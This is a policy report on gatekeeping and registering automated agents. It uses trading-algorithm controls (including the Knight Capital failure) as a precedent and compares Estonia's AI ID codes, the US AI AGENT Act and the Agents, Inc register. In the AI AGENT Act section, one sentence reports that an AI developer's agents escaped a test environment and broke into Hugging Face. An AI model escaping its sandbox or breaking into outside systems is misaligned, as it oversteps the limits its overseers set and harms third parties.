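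A version licence would still not cover the setting in which each copy works. Software that passed in a service where pharmacists could reach a doctor within minutes might be unsafe in one where they could not reach a doctor at weekends. Each service that used the software would therefore need a separate permission as well, covering its staff, drug list and handling of referrals.

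## Trading algorithms and financial agents

A trading algorithm is a program that decides what to buy or sell and at what price. It may send thousands of orders a second, so people can't check each one first, the way doctors can check each of Doctronic's prescription renewals before a pharmacy receives it. Financial regulators have instead required automatic controls between the algorithm and the market. These controls are the closest working precedent for regulating AI agents that act faster than people can follow.

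### The broker as gatekeeper

Only members can send orders directly to a US stock exchange, and members must be brokers or dealers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can suspend or revoke their registration. Some brokers used to let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, and the brokers didn't check the orders first. The SEC ended this with its market access rule, adopted in November 2010.

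The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) makes the broker that provides the market connection responsible for controlling risk. The broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. SEC staff guidance adds that only authorised people may use the connection, and that surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

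A broker can enforce a trading limit without understanding the algorithm that places the orders. Suppose a fund has a limit of $50 million and its program tries to buy $60 million of shares. The broker's system rejects the order that crosses the limit, whether the program has found a bargain or malfunctioned. The same check would work on orders from a simple spreadsheet or an AI agent.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

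Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying with the market access rule, a software fault nearly bankrupted it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, and didn't test the function again. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight began installing it on 27 July, but a technician missed one of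 the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. Total trading on the exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*). According to a case study by the consultant Dolfing (2019), the exchange's analysts had traced the extra volume to Knight by 9:34, and the exchange then alerted the firm.

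Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started running Power Peg too.

Dolfing says Knight shut the router down at 9:58, while the SEC says the orders continued for about 45 minutes, which would be until 10:15. Trading volume peaked at 9:58, at about six times its recent average, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. This pattern could fit a shutdown that began at 9:58 and took several minutes to finish.

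By then the router had turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion.

Knight asked for the trades to be cancelled, but the exchange rules allowed this only for six stocks, whose prices had moved by more than 30%. Goldman Sachs bought the unwanted positions at a discount. Knight first put its loss at $440 million, or about $10 million a minute (Popper, 2012). By October the figure was $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). A group of investors saved the firm with $400 million, but many customers stayed away. Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reported that volume on Knight's system for high-speed traders fell 44% in August.

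In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty came 14 months after the failure and was less than 3% of the loss, so Knight's trading losses gave other brokers a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the penalty did.

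### Which control would have stopped it

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. But that check would have protected Knight only against installation mistakes. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally used test data in live trading. It responded with narrow fixes to that system and didn't consider whether other systems could send bad orders.

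A more general safeguard would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer had asked for 1,000 shares and the router had already bought 1,000, the safeguard would have blocked the next purchase, whatever the cause. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to the router.

An automatic capital limit would also have worked. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. A proportional loss would have been around $7 million.

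Switching the router off at 9:34, when the exchange identified Knight, would have been slower but still valuable. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $41 million in four minutes, and the actual loss would probably have been smaller because the extra trading was still building up.

Knight had a control that limited how far an order's price could be from the market price. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, because customers had sent them before the market opened. It would have missed much of the trading anyway, since only 37 of the 154 stocks moved in price by more than 10%.

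The market access rule already required automatic capital limits and checks for duplicate orders. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed the annual certificate, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

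Knight was checking its own orders. A broker that connects someone else's algorithm to the market has more reason to be suspicious, because it may have to cover the losses if the customer can't. An AI company that runs its own agents and also approves their actions would have the same conflict of interest as Knight. An outside gatekeeper, such as the exchange, therefore needs its own power to cut a firm off.

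### European tags, tests and kill functions

Before Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect in May 2013, firms that traded at high speed with their own money and had no customers could operate without a financial licence. The act required these firms, including foreign ones trading on a German exchange, to get a licence from BaFin, the German financial regulator. Traders also had to mark orders that came from an algorithm and identify the algorithm.

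The European Union introduced similar requirements in January 2018 under rules known as MiFID II. A firm must tell its regulator and the exchange that it uses trading algorithms, but it doesn't need approval for each one. The firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then introduce it cautiously, with limits such as the number of orders it can send. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

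The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders, and exchanges must have one too. A kill function can't undo completed trades. It could have prevented further losses at Knight, but Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

European firms give each trading algorithm an identification code. The firm chooses the code, which must be unique to that set of programming code or trading strategy, and includes it in the records of the algorithm's orders and trades. One field in these records identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the one responsible for carrying it out. If someone manipulates a share price, an investigator can use the identification code to pick out one algorithm's activity from millions of records.

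The identifier belongs to the algorithm's design, so eight servers running the same algorithm would normally share one identifier. At Knight, the orders that triggered Power Peg carried the setting meant for the new program, so the router might have labelled them with the new program's identifier and strengthened the engineers' mistaken suspicion of that program. An identifier that also named the server and included a digital fingerprint of its software would have shown that the trouble started on the eighth server. The bicycle shop's agent would need a similarly specific identifier.

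### India's numbers for retail algorithms

These European rules are mainly for professional firms. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) published a framework for ordinary investors, many of whom already used programs to send orders through their brokers' software connections. SEBI postponed the original August 2025 start, and the framework has applied to all brokers since April 2026.

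The broker registers an algorithm with the exchange, which issues a unique identifier that the algorithm's orders must carry. The broker must get the exchange's approval before anyone modifies the algorithm. Customers connect with individual keys from fixed internet addresses, so a stolen key won't work from just any computer. The exchange must be able to stop orders from one identifier, so that it can block a faulty algorithm without cutting off the broker's other customers.

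In India, people who write a program for their own trading have to register it only if it sends more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. The stock market is open for six and a quarter hours a day, so an unregistered program could send up to 225,000 orders a day. The threshold keeps a student's experiment out of the approval process, but it is based on speed rather than potential damage, and an AI agent could put someone's entire savings into one share with a single order.

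India has stricter rules for algorithms whose logic the user can't see, which it calls "black boxes". The provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again. A company selling an AI system that picks shares would probably come under these rules. Registering again could be a heavy burden if SEBI treated every retraining as a change of logic.

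### Registering programmers and inspecting their code

The United States also regulates some of the people behind trading algorithms. Since January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has required brokers' employees to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy, or for supervising that work day to day. They must pass an examination that covers trading and market rules but not programming.

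This registration works somewhat like a pilot's certificate, because FINRA can bar an individual from the industry as well as fine the firm. But it wouldn't have prevented Knight's failure, because the technician who missed a server was installing software, not designing a strategy, and knowing market rules better wouldn't have revealed the omission.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, tried to go further in November 2015 by proposing Regulation AT. The rule would have required some trading firms to register and adopt new risk controls. They would also have had to keep their algorithms' source code available for the CFTC and the Department of Justice to inspect without a subpoena, a formal demand that the recipient can challenge in court.

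Trading firms strongly objected to the inspections. A competitor who saw a firm's source code could copy its strategy or work out how to trade against it, and the firms doubted that the government could keep the code safe from hackers. They also wanted to keep the legal protection of a subpoena. In November 2016 the CFTC revised the proposal so that the commission itself would have to approve each demand for code, but the new version still didn't require a subpoena. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, a leading opponent of the plan, became the agency's chairman the following year. The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and later adopted broader principles that require exchanges to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading.

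The firms had a good argument, and regulators lost less than it might seem. At Knight, the new code worked correctly on seven servers, so an inspector would also have needed to know what was installed on the eighth. An inspector would learn even less from an AI agent's source code, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from the model's trained parameters. Tests of the agent and records of what it did would usually be more useful. Investigators can still subpoena the code after an accident.

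### AI agents that may need a financial licence

In Britain, a company generally needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to give financial advice, arrange loans or provide payment services. *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, sets out the FCA's expectations for AI agents. It is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

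Whether a company needs authorisation from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for an AI agent depends on what the agent does. Stan (2026) explains in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company may need authorisation when its agent goes from giving information to acting. For example, a company may not need authorisation for a chatbot that explains how mortgages work, but it might for an agent that arranges one. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA warned that a company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Some products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change.

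The licence would belong to the company, not to each customer's agent. The regulator has powers to intervene against unauthorised services and says it will use them if necessary. Providing a regulated service without authorisation can be a crime in Britain. Customers can often get out of the resulting agreement and recover their money, though foreign companies may be hard to pursue.

The bicycle shop probably wouldn't need authorisation to use software to pay its own bills, because it isn't providing a financial service to anyone else. A firm that sold agents to thousands of shops and moved money on their behalf might need authorisation. If a bank supplied the agent, the bank and its senior managers would be responsible for it, even if another company had built the model.

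The FCA also expects financial firms to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. A firm has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the agent is allowed to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA had also outlined good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

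Existing payment law doesn't fit spending limits on AI agents well. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend £100 a month. The customer has approved the budget but none of the individual purchases, so if the agent buys the wrong thing, it is unclear whether the payment was "unauthorised" and who must cover the loss. Under British rules, the bank or other payment company generally bears the cost of unauthorised payments.

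The FCA has said it will rely on existing frameworks and doesn't plan extra regulations for AI. Its Mills Review of AI in financial services points to gaps in those frameworks. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the review says consumers must be able to give agents limited authority that they can withdraw and others can verify. It also discusses agent identifiers. The United Kingdom doesn't currently define agent identity, and the review warns that companies may develop incompatible standards. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reports that Mills asked the government to examine whether the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under the FCA's rules.

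The FCA is also working with the regulators for competition, data protection and communications through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In October the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers. The DRCF (2026) says the letter gives an update on the regulators' joint work and states what they expect from companies launching these agents.

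The letter included a complaint that companies' engagement with the regulators "has not been consistently early or open", according to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026). Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK Government Digital Service, welcomed the letter but criticised the government for not publishing a position on agents that use public services. The FCA can refuse a company permission to handle payments, but that wouldn't settle whether an agent may apply for someone's benefits.

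American regulators are also adapting existing duties. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) has a section on the market access rule and a new one on generative AI. The law firm Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that brokers may need new ways to supervise autonomous agents, including tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. Any share orders these agents place must still pass the broker's automatic checks.

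### Where else there is a licensed gate

Anyone can copy a trading algorithm, but the copy can't trade on a stock exchange without a broker. This requirement is the main reason financial regulation works as well as it does. An algorithm's orders have to pass through a firm that the regulator already licenses, so the regulator doesn't have to search the internet for unlicensed algorithms. The firm can check each order before it causes harm, and it can lose money or its licence if it lets a bad one through.

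Brokers' checks on orders don't catch every problem. A program can manipulate prices by placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled, and each order may look normal by itself. Many algorithms reacting to the same event can also cause a crash, even if each stays within its limits. Exchanges therefore need ways to pause trading across the market. Some cryptocurrency exchanges have no brokers, so a program with its own digital wallet can trade on them directly.

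Other activities vary widely in how much a gatekeeper can control.

| Activity | Possible gate | What it can check | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading listed shares | Broker | Price, size and total exposure | Manipulation that looks like normal trading |
| Paying a supplier | Bank or card company | Amount, recipient and signs of fraud | Cryptocurrency |
| Obtaining a prescription drug | Pharmacy | The prescription and the prescriber | Illegal sellers |
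| Selling a house | Land registry | The owner's identity and the documents | Convincing forgeries |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Manufacturer | The customer and the genetic sequence | A manufacturer that doesn't check |
| Sending an email | Email provider | Spam and known malicious files | A private mail server |
| Breaking into a computer | None that every attack must pass | Nothing | Not needed |

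The bank is the most useful place to control spending by the bicycle shop's agent. Banks already check card payments automatically, and the $500 weekly limit, like a broker's capital limit, still applies if the agent's instructions change or someone hijacks it. The shop's owner can raise the limit to $50,000 only if the bank agrees, and the bank could first ask for more evidence about the agent, just as a broker can before raising a customer's trading limit.

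But the agent can do some damage before it pays for anything. It could email a supplier and order 10,000 inner tubes on credit, and the bank would learn of the order only when the bill came due. Even then, the bank would see the supplier's name and the amount, but not that the shop needed only forty tubes of each size.

A government can sometimes create a point of control by closing off other means of access. India did this when it stopped brokers from offering open software connections and required each customer to use an identifiable one. Platforms might similarly control access for personal agents. But a bank or platform could then reject a competitor's agents and call it a safety measure, so a fair scheme would need published access conditions and a way to appeal refusals.

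## Registers for agents that act on a person's behalf

The owner of the bicycle shop could give the purchasing agent the password to the shop's account on a wholesaler's website. The agent's logins would then look like the owner's, so the wholesaler wouldn't know that software was placing the orders and couldn't set a lower spending limit for it or query a strange order.

Three proposals from 2026 address this problem, and each would register something different. Estonia's government wants to give people a separate code for their agents. A bill in the US Senate would register the companies that supply agents. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes registering the agents themselves under a system modelled on company law.

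### Estonia's AI identity codes

On 17 June 2026 the Estonian prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced a plan for "AI ID codes". According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026), an agent would get limited powers to act for a person or an organisation, and others could check those powers. For example, the owner could let the agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a certain sum. People would no longer have to give an AI assistant the same online access they have themselves.

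Estonia's plan extends a system that Estonians already use to act for one another, as Luukas Ilves explained in *Built for Delegation* (2026). Some news reports wrongly took it to mean that Estonia would grant legal rights to AI. State registers, banks and pharmacies all identify each resident by the same eleven-digit personal code. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under her own code, with permissions that the company has given her. Each permission records who granted it, who received it, what it covers and when it ends. Ilves counts at least 191 permissions that he can grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

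Software has no personal identification code, so nobody can name it as the recipient of a permission. Under the design Ilves describes, a person would request a second code for their agent, in the same format but beginning with 9 and stored in a separate register. The first digit of an ordinary code shows a person's sex and century of birth, and nobody alive has a code that begins with 9, so any official or computer system could recognise an agent's code from its first digit.

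Suppose the bicycle shop were in Estonia and its owner wanted an agent to help with the shop's monthly tax return. The owner could give the second code permission, lasting until the end of the year, to prepare returns but not submit them. The agent would log in under that code and fill in the figures, and the owner would review and sign them. If the agent tried to submit a return, the tax office's system would block it. The owner could later withdraw the permission without affecting their own access.

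The second code would belong to the person, whatever software they used. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, who once ran the Estonian government's information technology, as saying that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. Registering each version would be tedious, and most entries would soon be out of date. But a code that stays the same when the owner replaces the software can't show which software was running when something went wrong.

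### One agent for each person

The government turned the plan into a bill that autumn. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, initially wanted to let both individuals and companies register agents, and to allow each person several. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that she had narrowed the plan so that only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each. The government would see how the system worked before going further.

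A limit of one agent per person simplifies the trial and makes it clearer which agent acted. But someone with one agent for taxes and another for travel would have to leave one unregistered or let both use the same code. If they shared a code, nobody could tell from the records which agent had made a mistake. The limit also excludes companies, whose agents are likely to handle larger sums. If the bicycle shop traded as a company, it couldn't register its purchasing agent.

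Other parts of the government had 12 days to comment on the bill, according to Деловые ведомости's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026). Practitioners, lawyers and some state bodies criticised it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline. The only government body that had was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet.

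The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, which also governs the state's databases. Its stated aims were to show whether a person or an agent had acted, and to make agents' actions safe and traceable to someone. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). The bill must pass three readings in the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, to become law.

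### What an entry in the register proves

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments to the government, the company called the bill incomplete and contradictory and warned that it could be dangerous if adopted as written. Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, said that registering an agent would not make it secure, and that the agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card.

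Ansper's objection rests on the fact that Estonian personal codes aren't secret. They appear on invoices and class lists. Ilves compares the code to an address rather than a lock, because a person also needs an ID card or a phone app, with a PIN, to log in. If an agent's code were equally public and the agent had no strong way to prove its identity, anyone could claim to be that agent. The register would correctly show that the code belonged to the bicycle shop's owner, but it wouldn't prove that the owner's agent had sent a particular message.

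Ansper also warned that weak agents could make the whole system less secure. Suppose a thief can't copy the chip in the owner's ID card but can copy a password file that the agent keeps on a laptop. If the agent has permission to sign contracts, the thief can take out a loan without the card. Narrow permissions reduce this danger, since a stolen password that only lets someone view last year's tax return can't be used to borrow money. The June plan's limits on an agent's powers therefore matter as much as the code.

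Vahtras replied that the codes would only help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents their own identities. That reply addresses the fear that Estonia was about to create a new kind of legal person. It doesn't address Ansper's objection, because a label that separates people from machines is useful only if others can't easily fake it or leave it off.

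Vahtras used the example of people who give an agent their credit card details so that it can book a cheap flight and choose a seat. An airline in another country would have no reason to ask for an Estonian code, so the customer's card would be just as exposed as before. The code would be more useful on the websites of Estonian authorities and banks, which already use the country's identity system.

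The Estonian authorities are still working out how to check an agent's powers. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project on this question, running from May 2026 to April 2028. It separates permission to look up information, permission to act, and the power to approve or sign. For instance, an agent might be allowed to read a land record and fill in a building permit application, while its owner would still have to sign. If parliament passes the bill soon, Estonians may have codes for their agents long before public services agree on how to check them.

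### The AI AGENT Act and the right of entry

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act* on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. Warner's office presents the bill largely as a way to keep a few big companies from dominating the market for agents. A large online marketplace could, for example, admit its own shopping agent and block everyone else's. The bill would stop this by giving users the right to choose an agent and requiring large platforms to let it in.

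DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that the draft covers platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. They would have to provide an interface that works as well for competitors' agents as for their own. A platform could set reasonable security standards, but it would have to report each refusal and its reasons to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. Providers could appeal. A fair gatekeeper needs published conditions and appeals like these, but the FTC would still have to judge whether a security rule was really a way to exclude a competitor.

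In return, the companies that provide agents would have to register with the FTC and accept strict duties. They could not steer a customer towards a worse deal because a seller had paid them. They could not use the customer's data for advertising, or pass the agent's powers to another company without the customer's permission. The agent would have to record its actions as it took them, and the customer could read the record.

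The list that Warner's office calls a registry of AI agents would have entries for companies. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a list of providers, each of which would have to link every agent to the identity of the person it works for. A provider with three million customers would have one entry on the FTC's list and keep three million links itself. The government would avoid processing millions of registrations, but an investigator who wanted to know whose agent had placed an order would have to ask the provider or the platform.

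Outside organisations approved by the FTC would check providers' privacy and security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a certified provider would be presumed to comply with the bill unless someone proved otherwise. This would let the FTC concentrate on doubtful cases, but if providers chose and paid their own certifiers, a lenient certifier might attract the most business.

### Three ways to stop an agent

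The bill provides separate ways to stop one agent and to stop all of a provider's agents. A customer could cancel an agent's authorisation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or develop technical standards for making cancellations take effect in real time. A platform could refuse an agent that broke the platform's security rules. The FTC could remove the provider from the register, which would end its right to use the platforms' interfaces for any customer.

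Suppose one of the provider's three million customers told an agent to flood a marketplace with fake reviews. The marketplace could cut off that agent the same day. Removing the provider from the register would make more sense if it had secretly sold every customer's purchase history. But removal would leave three million people without an agent until they found another provider, so the FTC might hesitate to do it for anything less serious.

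Fines would give the FTC an alternative. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that penalties could apply for each user affected. Even at $100 per user, misusing the data of three million users would cost a provider $300 million. That could ruin a start-up, but one of the largest technology companies might be able to afford it.

Removal from the register would not ban the provider's agents altogether. CyberScoop reported that under the June draft, the FTC couldn't stop platforms from using providers that fell short of its standards, so a platform could still admit an unregistered provider by private agreement. Smaller websites, including most of the suppliers that sell inner tubes to the bicycle shop, could accept any agent they liked.

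An agent can also avoid the official interface by controlling its user's web browser. It clicks the same buttons as the user, so the platform may not notice the difference. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't deal with this method. This omission is serious because registration would be expensive for the providers that most need supervision. A company that makes its money from advertising would have to give up that income to register. It could instead keep the income and offer a free agent that works through customers' browsers.

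The bill also leaves open who pays for an honest mistake. In an example from Davis Wright Tremaine, a user asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a room that costs far more than expected. The provider is registered, the user authorised the agent and the platform checked both facts. These checks don't determine whether the user, the provider or the hotel should bear the extra cost, or whether the booking binds the user.

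On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Warner cited the incident, but the bill mainly concerns agents that consumers authorise to use large platforms. Its register would not obviously have covered agents that a developer was still testing. The bill is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

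### The three tiers of *Agents, Inc*

Werbach's register would list agents, and their owners would choose how much to commit to. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, so the legal system could identify it. If the bicycle shop's agent placed a strange order, the supplier could quote the identifier in a complaint, and a court could use it to connect the order to other records of the same agent. The owner would gain little directly, apart from the trust of suppliers who preferred identifiable agents.

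Standard registration adds information about what the agent does and who is responsible for it, and gives the owner limited liability in return. Werbach compares this to founding a company. A company doesn't exist as a separate legal entity until someone registers it, and its shareholders normally can't lose more than they invested. Registering an agent would likewise create a new kind of legal object. A court could remove the protection from an owner who abused it, just as courts sometimes make shareholders pay a sham company's debts.

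Full registration would require the agent's owner to post a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available if the owner fails to pay what they owe. A smart contract, a program that can hold money and release it under set conditions, would manage the bond. The owner would also adopt a "Ricardian contract", an agreement that both people and software can read, to set out how to resolve disputes.

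Suppose the shop's agent has a $20,000 bond and orders 10,000 inner tubes by mistake. The supplier spends $6,000 packing and shipping them before the shop cancels. The supplier could claim the $6,000 through the agreed procedure and, if it won, collect the money from the bond. Without the bond, it might have to sue the shop in another state, which could cost more than $6,000.

Bonds would be expensive for companies with many agents. A company that had to set aside $20,000 for each of 100,000 agents would tie up $2 billion. An insurer might instead guarantee the bonds for a fee. At 2%, this would cost $400 per agent a year, or $40 million a year for all of them. Such a company would probably register fewer agents, or try to cover thousands of copies with one entry.

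Werbach proposes keeping the register on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. This could let a supplier in one country check an agent from another without relying on either government, and a program could automatically downgrade an agent whose bond had run out. But if a thief registered an agent in the shop's name, the owner would need someone with the authority to correct the record. If the register had no central office, its designers would have to decide in advance who held that authority.

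### Limited liability as a reward

Limited liability would attract a bicycle shop owner who traded in their own name, since they could otherwise lose their home because of an agent's mistake. It would appeal less to an owner whose company already protected their personal property. Registering the agent might still protect the rest of the shop's assets from the agent's losses, but a business can often get similar protection by giving the agent's work to a subsidiary.

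The protection also shifts losses to other people. If the law capped the shop's liability at $20,000 and the agent caused $60,000 of damage, the victim would lose $40,000. A supplier could see the cap in advance and ask for a larger bond, but a charity whose website crashed under thousands of requests from the agent would have had no chance to negotiate. A fair version of the scheme could apply the cap only to claims from people who chose to deal with the agent, and require enough insurance to compensate everyone else.

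*Agents, Inc* relies on insurers to make the system grow. Insurers need to know how many agents exist as well as how many cause losses. If 10,000 registered purchasing agents led to 50 claims a year, averaging $8,000 each, an insurer would expect to pay $40 per agent and could set a premium slightly above that. Without a register, it would know about the 50 claims but not about the 9,950 agents that led to none. Cheaper insurance would encourage more owners to register, and their data would make prices more accurate, without a government having to make registration compulsory.

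This cycle could be slow to start, because the first insurers would have little data and would charge more to be safe. The data could also be unrepresentative. If mainly careful owners registered, premiums based on their records would be too low for everyone else, while a generous liability cap might attract owners of unusually dangerous agents.

A registered agent might also go beyond its stated function. The shop might register an agent to buy inner tubes and later let it negotiate a lease. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that Werbach's scheme deals with this afterwards, through liability, bonds and dispute resolution. The landlord could be compensated, but the register would not have stopped the agent from signing. A bank's payment limit or an Estonian permission that covers only tax returns can prevent the action itself.

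Others have borrowed from company law. Fortune (2026) published an argument for a Delaware proposal to create an "artificial intelligence company", which would give an autonomous system a legal identity and its victims a defined target for claims. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* similarly compares this kind of entity to the corporation, which gave people harmed by a large enterprise a registered name to sue and identifiable assets to claim against. But a legal identity helps victims only if there is money to pay their claims, so the bond matters more to them than the legal form.

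### Five questions for the three designs

The three registers differ most in what they list, and this affects how precisely anyone can respond to a problem.

| Question | Estonia's agent code | AI AGENT Act | *Agents, Inc* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register? | A code for an agent, tied to one person | The company that provides agents | The agent, with its deployer from the second tier |
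| Who checks it? | The state can confirm who the owner is, but registration alone doesn't test the agent | The FTC and outside certifiers check the provider | Insurers have a reason to check agents with bonds |
| How does anyone spot a violator? | An online service looks for the agent's code | A platform checks the provider's registration and the user's authorisation | The other party asks for an identifier |
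| What can someone withdraw? | The agent's permissions | The user's authorisation, access to a platform or the provider's registration | Limited liability, or money from the bond |
| What escapes? | Company agents at first, and agents that use their owner's login | Agents that work through a browser, and dealings on smaller websites | Agents whose owners see no benefit in registering |

Withdrawing a permission in Estonia or an authorisation under the AI AGENT Act could take seconds if the technical systems worked well. Removing a provider from the FTC's list would probably take much longer, since the provider could lose its whole business and would want a chance to defend itself. A claim against a bond would come after the damage.

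Only the AI AGENT Act requires anything like an inspection, and that inspection covers privacy, security and loyalty to the user. None of the three would test how well the bicycle shop's agent estimated the number of tubes the shop needed.

### Registers that open doors

All three designs rely mainly on rewards. An Estonian with an agent code could give software a few permissions instead of a full login. A registered American provider could enter platforms that might otherwise block it. An owner who followed Werbach's scheme could get limited liability and perhaps cheaper insurance. People who didn't register would miss these benefits, but running an unregistered agent would not in itself be an offence.

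This kind of register is easier to introduce. Owners who want the benefits will come forward, so a government doesn't have to find every agent in the country or decide exactly which programs count as agents. People can ignore a badly designed scheme, so a small first version, like Estonia's, can reveal problems without disrupting everyone's business.

Fraudsters have little reason to join a voluntary register. Careless owners may not join either if registering takes ten minutes and giving an agent their password takes ten seconds. But voluntary registration can make fraud easier to find. If 90% of the agents visiting a bank's website identified themselves, the bank could concentrate on unexplained automated visits from the other 10%.

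A voluntary register can also become compulsory in practice. If Estonia's tax office, banks and hospitals all refused agents without a code, an owner would have to register an agent, do the work personally or secretly lend the agent a login, even though registration would still be voluntary by law. Before important services start to require registration, the register's designers should therefore consider who can't join, such as companies under the first version of Estonia's scheme.

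### Registers that forbid the unregistered

A compulsory register needs rules for the agent's owner and for everyone who deals with the agent, and Arbel and colleagues propose both. They would require agents taking "economically significant actions" to have a valid registration as an "A-corp", the legal entity they have designed for AI agents, and to show it when making a deal. Businesses and platforms would have to check the registration, much as banks check their customers' identities, and those that failed to do so could share liability for any damage the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the financial system, and anyone who presented false credentials could face criminal penalties.

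The duty to check matters because an agent may have no owner the authorities can find. Broughel, in a critique of a similar proposal, points out that it is hard to impose requirements on an agent when nobody is responsible for it. The proposal avoids this problem by imposing requirements on the companies that sell the agent computing power, move its money or sign its contracts.

Broughel calls this an "operation chokepoint" for AI agents, after a US Justice Department programme of the 2010s that investigated banks serving businesses with a high risk of fraud. Critics of that programme said it led banks to drop lawful customers too. Companies that face liability for unregistered agents might also turn away lawful customers. Suppose a supplier makes $5 on an order and believes it has a one in 1,000 chance of having to pay $10,000 because the buyer was an unregistered agent. The expected cost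 is $10, so the supplier would do better to refuse every order that looked automated unless it could check the buyer's registration for less than $5.

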